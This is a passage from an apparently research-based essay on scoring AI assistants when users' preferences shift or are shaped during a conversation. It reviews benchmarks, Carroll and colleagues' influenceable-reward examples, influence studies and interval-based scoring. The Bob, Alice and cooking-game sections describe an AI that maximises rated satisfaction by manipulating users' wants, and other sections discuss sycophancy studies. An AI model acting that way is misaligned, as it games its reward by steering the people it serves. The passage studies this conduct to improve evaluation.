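Triggered preferences were the hardest kind in shopping, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23 on them and 0.80 on hard underspecified ones. In travel, it scored 0.65 on triggered preferences and 0.61 on unachievable ones. It may have scored higher on triggered preferences in travel partly because an assistant can more easily come across the right detail among about 14 options per booking than among the shopping site's more than a million products.

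The shopping result depends on only about 35 triggered preferences. In tests, the simulator also revealed triggered preferences only 78% of the times it should have in shopping and 75% in travel, so an assistant could mention the right feature without learning the preference. Prompting the models to consider before each step whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences didn't reliably improve their scores.

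### Changing the request partway through

Other researchers start with tasks that have a known answer and turn them into conversations in which the user's request changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, do this by working backwards. If the original task were to book a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn, the steps would be:

1. Separate the goal (booking a table) from the details (vegan, Brooklyn).
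2. Invent an earlier value for a detail, so that the user first says New York and later corrects it to Brooklyn.
3. Invent an earlier goal that shares some details, such as finding a restaurant before booking one.
4. Spread all of this over several turns, so that by the last turn the user wants exactly what the original task specified.

The original benchmark's checker can then score the final answer. Tack and colleagues ignore the assistant's earlier answers.

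The tests covered mathematics, database queries, web search and software repair, with six changes of request per conversation. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% in mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% in search and from 86% to 80% in software repair. The drops varied widely among the nine models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 36% to 15% in search but did not drop in software repair. Three models fell to zero in software repair, but this is weak evidence of how they handle a change of request, because some used up their allowance of tool calls before finishing.

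Accuracy depended more on the kind of change the user made than on whether the user changed anything. In mathematics, GPT 5.5 still scored 97.0% when the user corrected two details, but only 87.5% when the user switched goals twice. On database queries with two goal switches, restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the whole task came in one message.

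Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, test what happens when a user considers a change and then decides against it. In one problem, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, which costs $300. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead. If the user then accepts the change, the right answer is $150, and if the user rejects it, the answer is still $300. Chen and colleagues wrote both answers for each of 414 tasks before running any model. They then compared versions of the same tasks across eight models:

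| How the user gives the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Several turns, with two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Several turns, with a change the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Several turns, with a change the user rejects | 47.4% |

Most of the loss, 36.3 points, came from spreading the task over several turns. A rejected change added another 8.1 points to the loss. But two questions that changed nothing added 4.4, so the rejection itself accounts for perhaps 3.6. An accepted change added 5.6 points, only 1.1 more than the questions.

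The errors suggest that models sometimes keep using what the user has dropped. Of the answers that were right without the interruption but wrong after a rejected change, 60% contained the rejected value. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna calculated earnings with a $0.90 pay rate the user had rejected and answered $8 instead of $6. The problem also grows with repetition. In a test on four models, four rejected changes in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four rounds of clarifying questions.

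People who are still constructing a preference often try out ideas they later drop. The student might ask about the 2.3 kg laptop, decide it is too heavy and go back to the other two, and an assistant should be able to follow her. But in both of these benchmarks the designers decide in advance what the user will change, so the user changes it whatever the assistant says, like the man who gave up on a motorbike after watching a friend crash one.

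### The answer behind each simulated user

The table compares the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What changes during the conversation | Where the right answer comes from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoShop, by Saracay and colleagues | Which features the user is aware of | An item that a real person bought or rated highly | One model fell from 94.3% to 27.6% |
| DiscoverLLM, by Kim and colleagues | How specific the user's wants are | A finished story, article or drawing | Training raised one model's discovery score from 39.0% to 45.2% |
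| *ACCORD* | Which preferences the user reveals, and which fallbacks the user accepts | A product or booking that fits the scripted preferences | The best model met every preference less than 30% of the time |
| Evolving intent, by Tack and colleagues | The details and the goal, on a schedule | The answer to the original task | GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% in mathematics |
| Intent-Eval, by Chen and colleagues | One detail, if the user accepts the change | One of two answers fixed in advance | A rejected change cost 8.1 points |

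In all five, the designers fix the right outcome before the conversation starts. CoShop derives the user's wants from an item, and DiscoverLLM derives them from a finished work. ACCORD's shopping scenarios also start with a randomly chosen product, and the designers then work out why someone might want it. An assistant's reply can help the user become aware of a want, but it can't change the want itself. These simulated users are therefore discovering preferences, in Plott's sense, more than constructing them.

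Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they "model discovery rather than construction", so an assistant can only bring out possibilities that the user is already disposed toward. They add that their users appear to construct wants, because a user can't express a want until the assistant raises it. The difference between discovery and construction would appear only if the same user talked to two assistants that made different suggestions.

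CoShop and DiscoverLLM keep the fixed-target assumption almost intact, because it does not require users to be able to state what they want. Their latent targets satisfy all four of the assumption's conditions. In ACCORD, a triggered preference is meant to form during the conversation, but the script already contains its exact value.

Fixing the answer makes some useful measurements possible. Saracay and colleagues could show that gpt-5.2 included the target among its five clothing recommendations 65% of the time but that the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. Without a target, they couldn't have separated poor searching from poor explaining. Kim and colleagues could reward each reply as soon as the model wrote it, which makes training much easier. Chen and colleagues could estimate how much a rejected change hurts a model's performance by giving every model the same task with and without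 the change, which would be hard with people who change their minds when they like.

But a benchmark with a latent target also can't show the effects that experiments on constructed preferences have found. Suppose the student's target is laptop A, which weighs 1.1 kg, and an assistant shows only heavy laptops and praises their long battery life. Because its examples mention weight, the simulated student now wants a 1.1 kg laptop, whereas a real student might have come to care more about battery life. Likewise, a DiscoverLLM user whose hidden want is a cat will never come to prefer a dog, however many appealing dogs the assistant writes about. Descriptions, starting numbers and decoys can't shift these users' wants, so a good score doesn't show that an assistant avoids using them to steer people.

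The target can also be too narrow. An assistant might accurately explain the trade-off between weight and battery life, and a real student might then happily buy laptop B. If the target was laptop A, a score like CoShop's would count that as a failure. CoShop's targets come from real purchases, which presumably depended partly on what the shop was displaying that day, and the same shopper might have been just as pleased with several of the other 37,569 items in the clothing catalogue. ACCORD allows for this to some extent by giving partial credit and accepting fallbacks, but its designers set those in advance too.

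Simulated users in CoShop and DiscoverLLM also never drop a want once they have it, but real people do. For example, some participants in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed their criteria after seeing what the system could produce. Saracay and colleagues point out that never dropping a want makes their simulated shoppers easier to work with than real ones. Real shoppers could be harder to help than the 27.6% suggests, because they change their minds, or easier to please, because more than one item would have suited them.

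## What if the assistant shapes the want it is scored on?

A simulated student in a benchmark keeps the same want throughout, but a real student may change her mind. When an assistant recommends a laptop, it decides which machines to list, which to put first and what to mention about each, and any of these decisions can change what she wants. If the developer then asks how satisfied she is, her answer partly measures the assistant's effect on her.

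An assistant can earn a high satisfaction score by finding a laptop that fits the student's want, or by shifting her want towards one it has already found. A judge who sees only the score can't tell which happened. Training on such scores makes the problem worse, because it reinforces whatever behaviour produced them, and changing a weak preference may be easier than searching a large catalogue.

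Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, its best strategy might be to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food. Alice would then be truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

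### Three ways to score one conversation

The usual model of a system that learns from rewards has one fixed reward function, which scores each action. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with a person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

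In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to (or remains) his original self. Each version of Bob gives points to each action:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Changed Bob | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even at times when he would believe them, whereas changed Bob wants to see them even at times when he wouldn't believe them.

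The total score for a conversation of H steps is the sum of R_θ(action at step t), but someone has to decide which θ to use. θ could be Bob's state at the start (θ₀), after the last action (θ_H) or when each action happens (θ_t). Suppose Bob starts as his original self and the conversation has three steps.

| Whose want counts | Leave him alone three times | Show him theories three times | Higher score |
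|---|---|---|---|
| Initial want | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Final want | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show theories |
| Want at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show theories |

Scoring by the final want gives the system the most freedom, because original Bob's objections don't count. Even in a one-step conversation, showing him the theories scores 100 with the Bob it creates, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models comes close to this rule, because people judge a response after reading it. A rating at the end of a conversation has the same weakness.

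If each step is scored by what Bob wants at that step, his first objection counts, but his later approval eventually outweighs it. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, but from three steps on, showing them earns more. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for certain changes that can't be undone. If one of these changes raises the long-run average score per step, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score best by causing it.

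They give a milder example from a cooking game, in which a robot helps a player who enjoys serving soup but comes to like whichever job she does more often. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves handling onions can get three points of enjoyment per soup instead of one. Under either of these rules, the robot may do best by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions.

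Scoring by the initial want protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would score best by keeping him one, and by converting him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant scored by that ambition would keep encouraging him even after he had come to hate the life. Scoring by the initial want would also penalise teaching. Suppose the student initially prefers the 1.1 kg laptop, then learns from the assistant that her lecture halls have no sockets and buys the one that runs for fifteen hours instead. The assistant would be marked down because she didn't buy the laptop she first wanted.

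### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would probably say the system should leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and peace and quiet +10. Once she has exercised, she scores a nudge +100 and peace and quiet −100.

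Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the system should leave Bob alone needs a reason that isn't in the numbers, such as a judgement that exercise is good for her or that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller description of each case might contain that reason, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant from people's ratings.

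Choosing different numbers wouldn't fix this. If original Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score it −10,000, but changed Bob could then raise his own score to protect what he wants, and neither would have any reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them.

### Eight rules and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules in total. The other five try to limit influence or to choose the right judge in advance.

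| Rule | Whose want counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The wants the person would have had without the system | It gives no credit for improving on those wants, and still favours pushing Derek into poetry |
| Constrained | The want at each moment, but the system may not change how wants develop | In most of the examples, only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | The current want, looking one step ahead | It favours clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
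| Privileged | One want that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every want the person could come to have | It can leave doing nothing as the only option |

They found that all eight rules either encouraged influence that people might not want or were impractically cautious. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

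Under ParetoUD, their own proposal, a system may act only if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. It must also not choose a course of action if another course that passes this test is better for some version and worse for none. In Bob's case, original Bob gives 30 points to being left alone for three steps. He could give at most 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 to any course that includes a conspiracy theory, so the system must leave him alone.

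The same rule is too permissive for the student. Doing nothing would leave her without a laptop, and either laptop is better than none. With the invented scores used earlier, the lighter laptop, A, comes first if she cares more about weight, and B comes first if she cares more about battery life. The rule therefore allows an assistant to steer her to either one.

### What AI help does to people's answers

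Real people are harder to transform than Bob, but experiments show that AI help can change their answers. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), reports a study of 3,793 adults in the UK and US. BIT randomly assigned them to answer questions alone or with different amounts of help from a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question had two versions, and the gap between the answers to the two versions showed how much an irrelevant detail influenced people.

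| Question | Irrelevant detail | Gap without AI | Gap with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a booked hotel room or use a better, free one? | How much of the hotel's bill they had already paid | 29 points | 16 points |
| Which route to the airport next time? | Whether the safer route had happened to cause a delay | 32 points | 10 points |
| How many babies are born in the US each day? | A random number, 100 or 50,000 | 24,000 (median) | 2,000 (median) |
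| Which magazine subscription? | Whether a decoy was on the list | No sign of the expected effect | Larger than without AI |

The figures with AI come from the group that got the chatbot's advice before answering. Only 70% of that group finished the study, compared with 94% of the group without AI, and BIT found that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. If those who stayed were more patient and less prone to these errors, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

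We can say the AI's influence was mostly good in the first three questions. The free room is better whatever someone has already paid, the safer route is still safer after one bad trip, and about 9,900 babies are born in the US each day. The subscription question has no single right answer, because a reader may reasonably prefer either cheap online access or a more expensive package that includes the print edition.

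The chatbot's advice on subscriptions also changed with the menu. In BIT's user tests, it could warn that the expensive package was an anchor that pushed people towards the cheap one. When the menu included the decoy, the chatbot could identify it as a trick and still call the expensive package the most logical choice. Someone who followed this advice would have been more influenced by the menu than someone who decided alone.

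BIT then took the chatbot away and asked one new question about a decoy and one about money already spent. The groups that had used the chatbot did no better or worse than the others. If the advice had taught people a general lesson, we would expect some of it to carry over, but two questions are a weak test of that.

Writing assistants can influence people in a less visible way. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. An AI model received one of the three and wrote its own version of the person's paragraph. The researchers then asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

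People edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. The rate was below 30% even when the model received only a rating and had to supply the reasons itself. People may have left those paragraphs alone because the reasons matched their own, or because the text seemed close enough. A developer who counts an unedited draft as a success would treat both cases the same.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain why people accept such suggestions. Earlier experiments had found that writing with AI could change both the views people expressed and the opinions they held afterwards. To find out how, the researchers interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. People often started reading the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on those suggestions. They didn't notice the AI's influence and felt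 in full control because they could always edit the text, so their own reports would not have revealed how much the AI had contributed.

### Scoring the influence itself

Kanwal and Tran reply to Carroll and colleagues that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that a rule like ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They propose that developers keep trying to improve people's well-being while limiting how systems may change people. They call these limits meta-preferences and describe five. The table applies each to the student.

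| Standard | What the assistant should do | How a researcher might measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting her short-term wants against her goals and values | Ask which laptop suits each of them, and count the disagreements | The questions may help produce the answers |
| Reflective endorsement | Lead her to an outcome she supports when she looks back | Ask her after a term of carrying the laptop | The assistant may have shaped the want she judges by |
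| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast her wants move | Compare students who used the assistant with similar students who didn't | Someone must choose the comparison |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | Quiz her on weights and running times before and after | An accurate but one-sided reply passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open while her wants are unclear | Check which suitable laptops she knows she can still choose | A long list may only confuse her |

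Epistemic integrity is the easiest to measure because facts provide an independent standard. BIT's question about births uses a similar check. But both of the accurate replies that lead her to different machines would pass the quiz.

Reflective endorsement brings back the original problem because Kanwal and Tran judge the outcome by the person's preferences at the end, so Bob the contented conspiracy theorist would pass. They don't rely on this standard alone, and a limit on influence or a test of factual beliefs could rule out Bob's conversion.

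To measure bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences with the assistant to the same person's expected preferences under a baseline:

influence at step t = d(average θ_t with the assistant, average θ_t under the baseline)

Here d measures distance. They limit both the influence at each step and the total over the conversation. Nobody can observe the same student with and without the assistant, so a researcher would have to compare groups. Group averages can hide influence. Suppose the students' average weight on lightness is 0.5 without the assistant. If the assistant pushes half of them to 0.6 and the other half to 0.4, the average is still 0.5 and the measured influence is zero, although every student has moved. Comparing the spread of weights as well would reveal the change.

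The researcher must also choose a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest little or no intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For laptops, a plain list of machines might work, but its order could influence students too. A shop assistant would be a more realistic comparison but may steer customers harder than the AI does. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the limits for later research. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a single question about a laptop may need much less scrutiny than an AI companion that someone talks to every day.

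Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose judging an assistant by the standards of its role instead of by how well it satisfies one person's preferences. They suggest that a good assistant:

- doesn't presume to be certain about what the person wants, or assume that a preference in one setting applies in another;
- recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best;
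- respects the person's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating or restricting them;
- respects other people, and may refuse a request to harm them.

These standards partly avoid the circularity because a judge can apply many of them to the reply itself. The judge can check whether the assistant explained the trade-off between weight and battery life, and whether it declared a winner without knowing how far the student walks. Neither check depends on what she bought or how pleased she was. But people would still have to decide what counts as a good explanation, and their judgements of replies can be unstable too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide on the standards collectively.

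They also accept that scoring by preferences can work in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning travel, where they think people often know how to weigh quality against cost. The evidence on constructed preferences supports this better for familiar purchases, such as weekly groceries, than for unfamiliar ones, such as a first laptop.

Neutrality is harder to justify when a user asks for one recommendation. An assistant that always refused to choose would meet the second standard but not do what the user asked. The assistant could instead recommend laptop A and say that the choice depends on how much she minds carrying 600 extra grams.

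Researchers can at least measure people's opinions and their satisfaction separately. In one study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discuss three topics with assistants that differ in sycophancy, meaning how readily they flatter or agree with the user. Afterwards, people report their opinion and confidence again, and rate their trust in the assistant and their satisfaction with it. Researchers can use data like these to check whether the assistants people like most also change people's opinions most.

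### Informing and steering

Almost all useful help changes what people want. A doctor who mentions a side effect may make a patient want a different drug, and a good tutor may make a student want to study chemistry. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A judge that penalised every change in what users want would favour assistants that withheld useful information.

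One way to separate informing from steering is to ask whether the person's want changed because she learned something true and relevant. If she learns that her lecture halls have no sockets, she has a good reason to want a longer battery life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar idea, that an assistant should aim for what people would want if they knew more. They consider it only a partial solution, because people's wants can also drift or adapt to their surroundings without becoming better informed.

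A researcher could test for steering by supplying whatever the reply left out or played down. Suppose the student picks laptop A after a reply about weight, and the researcher then explains the difference in battery life just as fully. If she stays with A, the one-sided reply probably did little harm. If she switches to B, the reply may have steered her, or she may be following whatever she heard last. To tell which, the researcher would have to give other students the same two explanations in the opposite order. If students tend to choose the laptop that the last explanation favoured, then their choice depends on the order even when they have full information, and the judge has no single informed want to compare the first reply with.

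Another proposal is that influence is acceptable if people would still accept it after learning how it works. This would rule out hidden tricks, and it seems a reasonable demand of an assistant. But knowing about an influence may not remove it. In the BIT study, the number in the question about births swayed people who had no AI help, even though they had been told it was random. Some may have skipped the warning or not believed it. Even so, an assistant that told the student it was about to emphasise weight could change which laptop she picked.

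## Which parts of a request can be scored, and how?

An assistant can shape some parts of a request more easily than others. A reply may well determine how much battery life the student gives up for a lighter machine, but it is very unlikely to persuade her that she wanted a tablet. A judge who treats the request as a single preference will be too strict about the battery or too lenient about the tablet. The judge can instead score each part separately, only as strictly as the evidence about that part allows.

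### Four parts of a request

A request can involve up to four kinds of want:

- **Explicit constraints** are conditions that the user states and anyone can check.
- **Unsaid preferences** are firm preferences that the user leaves out, perhaps because they seem too obvious to mention.
- **Open trade-offs** are conflicts between things that the user cares about but hasn't weighed against each other.
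- **Unformed wants** don't exist yet. The user has no attitude to the matter and may acquire one when a reply brings it up.

Suppose a programmer types "fix the crash when someone uploads an empty file", and a man types "write a funny two-minute toast for my sister Ana's wedding to Tom". The table divides their requests and the student's into parts.

| | Laptop | Bug fix | Wedding toast |
|---|---|---|---|
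| Explicit constraints | It is a laptop and costs less than $900 | An empty file no longer causes a crash | It lasts about two minutes and names Ana and Tom |
| Unsaid preferences | It runs the software her course requires | Other uploads still work | It doesn't mention Ana's former boyfriends |
| Open trade-offs | Weight against battery life | A two-line patch against a tidier rewrite | Jokes against sincerity |
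| Unformed wants | Whether to take notes with a pen on the screen | Whether empty files should count towards a user's upload limit | Whether to say something to Tom's parents |

The first two rows cover most of what the programmer wants, because a judge can check nearly all of it by uploading an empty file and then a normal one. Those rows cover much less of the toast. A judge can check the names and count the words (two minutes is roughly 280), but the brother may still be unwilling to read aloud a toast that passes.

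Someone else could type the same words and belong in different rows. A student who carried a heavy bag at school for years may have a firm but unstated preference for a light laptop, and the judge can't tell this from the request. A judge who treats a firm preference as open lets a bad recommendation through, while one who treats an open trade-off as firm takes points from a good recommendation. An assistant can reduce both risks by asking what the student has carried before and whether it bothered her, since her experience is better evidence than a choice she makes on the spot.

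### What each part offers a scorer

The four parts differ in how many conditions of the fixed-target assumption they meet.

| | Existence | Completeness | Invariance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit constraints | Yes | Only between outputs that comply and outputs that don't | Mostly | Mostly, until the user revises them |
| Unsaid preferences | Yes | For the features they cover | Mostly | Mostly |
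| Open trade-offs | In part | Only when one option wins at every reasonable weight | No | No |
| Unformed wants | No | No | No | No |

Explicit constraints suit pass-or-fail scoring because they don't rank the outputs that comply. A judge who grades more finely has to rely on something other than the constraints.

Unstated preferences can be as firm as explicit constraints, but the judge has less evidence of them. Nearly every programmer wants normal uploads to keep working, so a judge can safely fail a patch that breaks them. The brother's wish to avoid Ana's former boyfriends is also easy to guess. But if he also wants Tom's old job left out, for reasons only the family knows, the judge should check whether the assistant took a needless risk or failed to ask an obvious question, since marking it down for a bad guess would mostly measure luck.

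People also leave out things they would consider important if they thought of them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out that someone who overlooks an important objective may ignore the information that distinguishes the options. The student may compare weights and batteries carefully but never check whether either machine runs her course software. A judge who knows the course can mark down a reply that also misses this, even if the student is delighted with it.

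Open trade-offs partly meet the existence condition. The student does want a lighter laptop and longer battery life, but she hasn't settled how much of one she would give up for the other. Unformed wants fall further short. If the assistant suggests a laptop with a pen and she loves the idea, the judge can credit the assistant with a useful suggestion and check whether the laptop supports a pen and costs less than $900. But she had no earlier want for the suggestion to match, so an assistant that never mentioned pens didn't get anything wrong.

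### From "constructed" to "no target"

A sceptic could object that this division is too generous, because the research on constructed preferences seems to remove the target altogether:

1. People construct their preferences when someone asks for them.
2. A preference that a person constructs when asked didn't exist before.
3. An output can't be right or wrong about a want that didn't exist.
4. So a request gives the scorer no target.

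The argument needs step 1 to hold for every preference, but Slovic claims only that people "often" construct them. Someone could defend the stronger claim by defining "constructed" loosely as "sensitive to context". *Values and preferences*, a review of what the word means, argues that preferences are always constructed in that sense. But step 2 fails under that definition, because a man who wants coffee more on cold mornings has a context-sensitive preference, and he had it before anyone offered him a cup.

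"Constructed" can also mean that people work out a preference when they choose. Step 2 also fails in this sense when the calculation has only one possible result, as with 17 times 24. Step 2 holds only when the result depends on how someone asks. The experiments show that this happens, especially with hard and unfamiliar choices, but not that it happens to every part of a request.

Step 3 is also too strong, because a want can be firm in some respects and missing in others. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and another with a loss of $10,000, using multipliers such as "twice as serious" or "half as serious".

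The multipliers hardly differed between the groups. An alcohol-related death averaged 0.91 of the standard in one group and 0.89 in the other, and the groups' averages for all 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94. In dollars, though, the answers imply a loss of about $910,000 for that death in one group and $8,900 in the other. These answers would give a scorer a fairly steady target for ranking causes of death but almost none for setting a price.

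Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that the result may have other explanations. For example, people may have ignored the dollar figure and treated the standard as an average death. Even then, the scorer could use people's rankings but not their prices. Similarly, the student's wishes about weight and battery life are firm in direction but not in amount.

### Is the $900 limit any firmer?

The spending limit is the most precise part of her request, but the advertisement for an $899 laptop may have anchored it. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein suggest that numbers can influence the prices people give because people may not have a well-defined preference. But the evidence that random numbers have this effect is weaker than they assume.

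Her experience with money may not help much either. Gregory and colleagues arrange goods by how much practice people have in buying them, from groceries through appliances, cars and homes to clean air and wilderness. They argue that the further a good is from groceries, the harder people find it to express its worth to them in dollars. A first laptop is probably near the appliances. If a different advertisement would have led her to type $700, the judge seems to have little reason to enforce $900.

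One reply is that a request is an instruction as well as evidence of what the user wants. If a customer orders a shelf 80 cm wide, the carpenter should build one that wide, whether she measured the alcove or guessed. In the same way, the student's $900 limit applies until she revises it, so the judge can hold the assistant to it without knowing what a laptop is worth to her. The limit meets the existence condition because she stated it.

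Whether the assistant did what she asked depends on the number she typed. A judge of the assistant usually doesn't have to decide whether she set herself a sensible limit, which depends partly on the advertisement.

A judge who treats requests as instructions still has to interpret them. If a user sets a $900 limit, sales tax may take an $850 laptop over it, and most people would probably want to hear about a much better machine at $905, although they wouldn't want the assistant to order it without asking.

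An instruction can also be a poor guide to what the person needs. Bond and colleagues cite a warning by Payne, Bettman and Schkade that people often choose badly because they work on the wrong problem, with objectives they wouldn't put first if they reflected. If the student's college lends laptops for free and the assistant knows this, following her instruction without telling her doesn't help her much.

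The hardest problem is that the assistant may cause the revision. Suppose a user raises her limit from $900 to $1,000 after the assistant tells her that no computer under $900 can run her course software. The new limit should count, because the assistant gave her relevant information. If she raises it after the assistant merely praises a $1,000 computer, the judge has a good reason to keep scoring against $900. Many cases will fall in between, so the judge should record the original limit, who first suggested changing it and what reason they gave.

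The reply also doesn't cover anything she gave no instruction about, such as trading weight for battery life. If she adds "you choose", she has delegated that decision, and choosing either laptop follows her instruction.

### Scoring with a range of weights

An evaluator can score an open trade-off without knowing the student's exact weights. In *Using Intervals for Global Sensitivity and Worst Case Analyses*, Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Lindstedt (2004) replace each exact weight with an interval and check which options still do well throughout it. They apply this method to decisions after a nuclear accident.

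Suppose the judge accepts any weight *w* on lightness from 0.4 to 0.6. Laptops A and B keep their earlier totals of 0.4 + 0.5*w* and 0.9 − 0.6*w*. Laptop C also costs $850. It weighs about 1.8 kg and runs for about six and a half hours, so it scores 0.2 on lightness and 0.3 on battery life, for a total of 0.3 − 0.1*w*.

A laptop's shortfall at a given weight is the highest total at that weight minus its own total. Because each total changes linearly with the weight, the judge only needs to check the two ends of the range and the point where A and B tie.

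| Weight on lightness | Best total | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | C's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.66 (B) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.40 |
| about 0.45 | 0.63 (A and B) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 (A) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The shortfall is 0 to 0.06 for A, 0 to 0.16 for B and 0.37 to 0.46 for C. Recommending C is wrong under every admissible weight. The judge can't rank A and B, because each is best under some weights in the range. Bernheim and Rangel's relation gives the same results if replies can move her weight anywhere in this range.

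Mustajoki and colleagues also let the scores vary, since those are uncertain too. If every score could be off by 0.1 in either direction, C would still rank below both A and B throughout the range.

The judge must compare laptops at the same scoring weight. A machine as light as A that runs for about forty minutes less has a total between 0.57 and 0.68, depending on the weight. That overlaps A's range of 0.60 to 0.70, but A has the higher total at every weight. Someone who looked only at the two ranges would wrongly conclude that the order was uncertain.

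Mustajoki and colleagues call an option's largest shortfall its possible loss of value and suggest it as one way of comparing the remaining options. The resulting order depends on where the range lies. A's largest shortfall is 0.06 and B's is 0.16, which favors A. If the range ran from 0.3 to 0.5, the largest shortfalls would be 0.17 for A and 0.05 for B, which would favor B.

It would also be a mistake to accept only laptops that could be the best. Laptop D weighs 1.4 kg, runs for about eleven hours and scores 0.6 on lightness and 0.62 on battery life. Its shortfall is between 0.02 and 0.09, so it is never the best choice, but its worst result is better than B's. Mustajoki and colleagues warn that dropping every option that can't come first may discard some that do reasonably well whatever happens. D could suit a student who doesn't know how much she values lightness against battery life.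 A judge who gives credit according to the size of the shortfall treats D fairly, which a judge with a single target item can't do.

### Who sets the range

C is worse than A on both features, so it loses whatever range of weights the judge allows. Other verdicts depend on the range. A 1.0 kg laptop that runs for less than four hours, scoring 1.0 for lightness and 0.1 for battery life, loses to A unless the weight on lightness is above 0.75. If the judge caps that weight at 0.6, choosing this laptop is a mistake. If the cap is 0.8, it is a reasonable choice for someone who cares mostly about lightness.

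If the range covers every weight a person could conceivably have, a laptop that scores higher across all of it is certainly better. But Mustajoki and colleagues note that such ranges easily become too wide to rank any of the options. They also allow narrower ranges, but the results then hold only if the true weight lies inside the range.

The student can help set the range without naming any weights. The judge could ask whether she would carry an extra 600 grams for various amounts of extra battery life. With the invented scores, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 fits someone who would refuse the extra 600 grams for 5.5 more hours, accept it for 12.5, and be unsure in between.

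*Presenting information on dental risk* describes the plan for a dental trial that used a similar procedure for prices. Patients see cards with amounts from 50 pence to £150 in random order and sort them into "would pay", "wouldn't pay" and "not sure". Shuffling the cards should reduce the influence of any starting number, and the "not sure" pile shows how wide a patient's range is. But her answers could still depend on whether the judge mentioned shoulders or sockets beforehand.

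The judge could also ask other students. Gregory and colleagues prefer to learn what matters from the people a decision affects, because experts who write the questions may leave out important values. However, differences between students aren't the same as one student's uncertainty. If half of them had a firm weight of 0.3 and the other half a firm weight of 0.7, a range that covered both groups would be too wide for any of them.

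Letting the benchmark's designer choose the range is easiest, but a developer testing its own assistant has a reason to choose a wide one, because a wide range makes almost any recommendation acceptable. The designer should at least fix and publish the range before running any assistant.

### A building code for asking

Some wants are important enough to justify helping people work them out before scoring anything. In 1999, Payne and colleagues described faults that can arise while people construct a preference and proposed a "building code" of guidelines for reducing them. They argued that the code must suit its purpose, which may be to predict a choice or to help design a good one.

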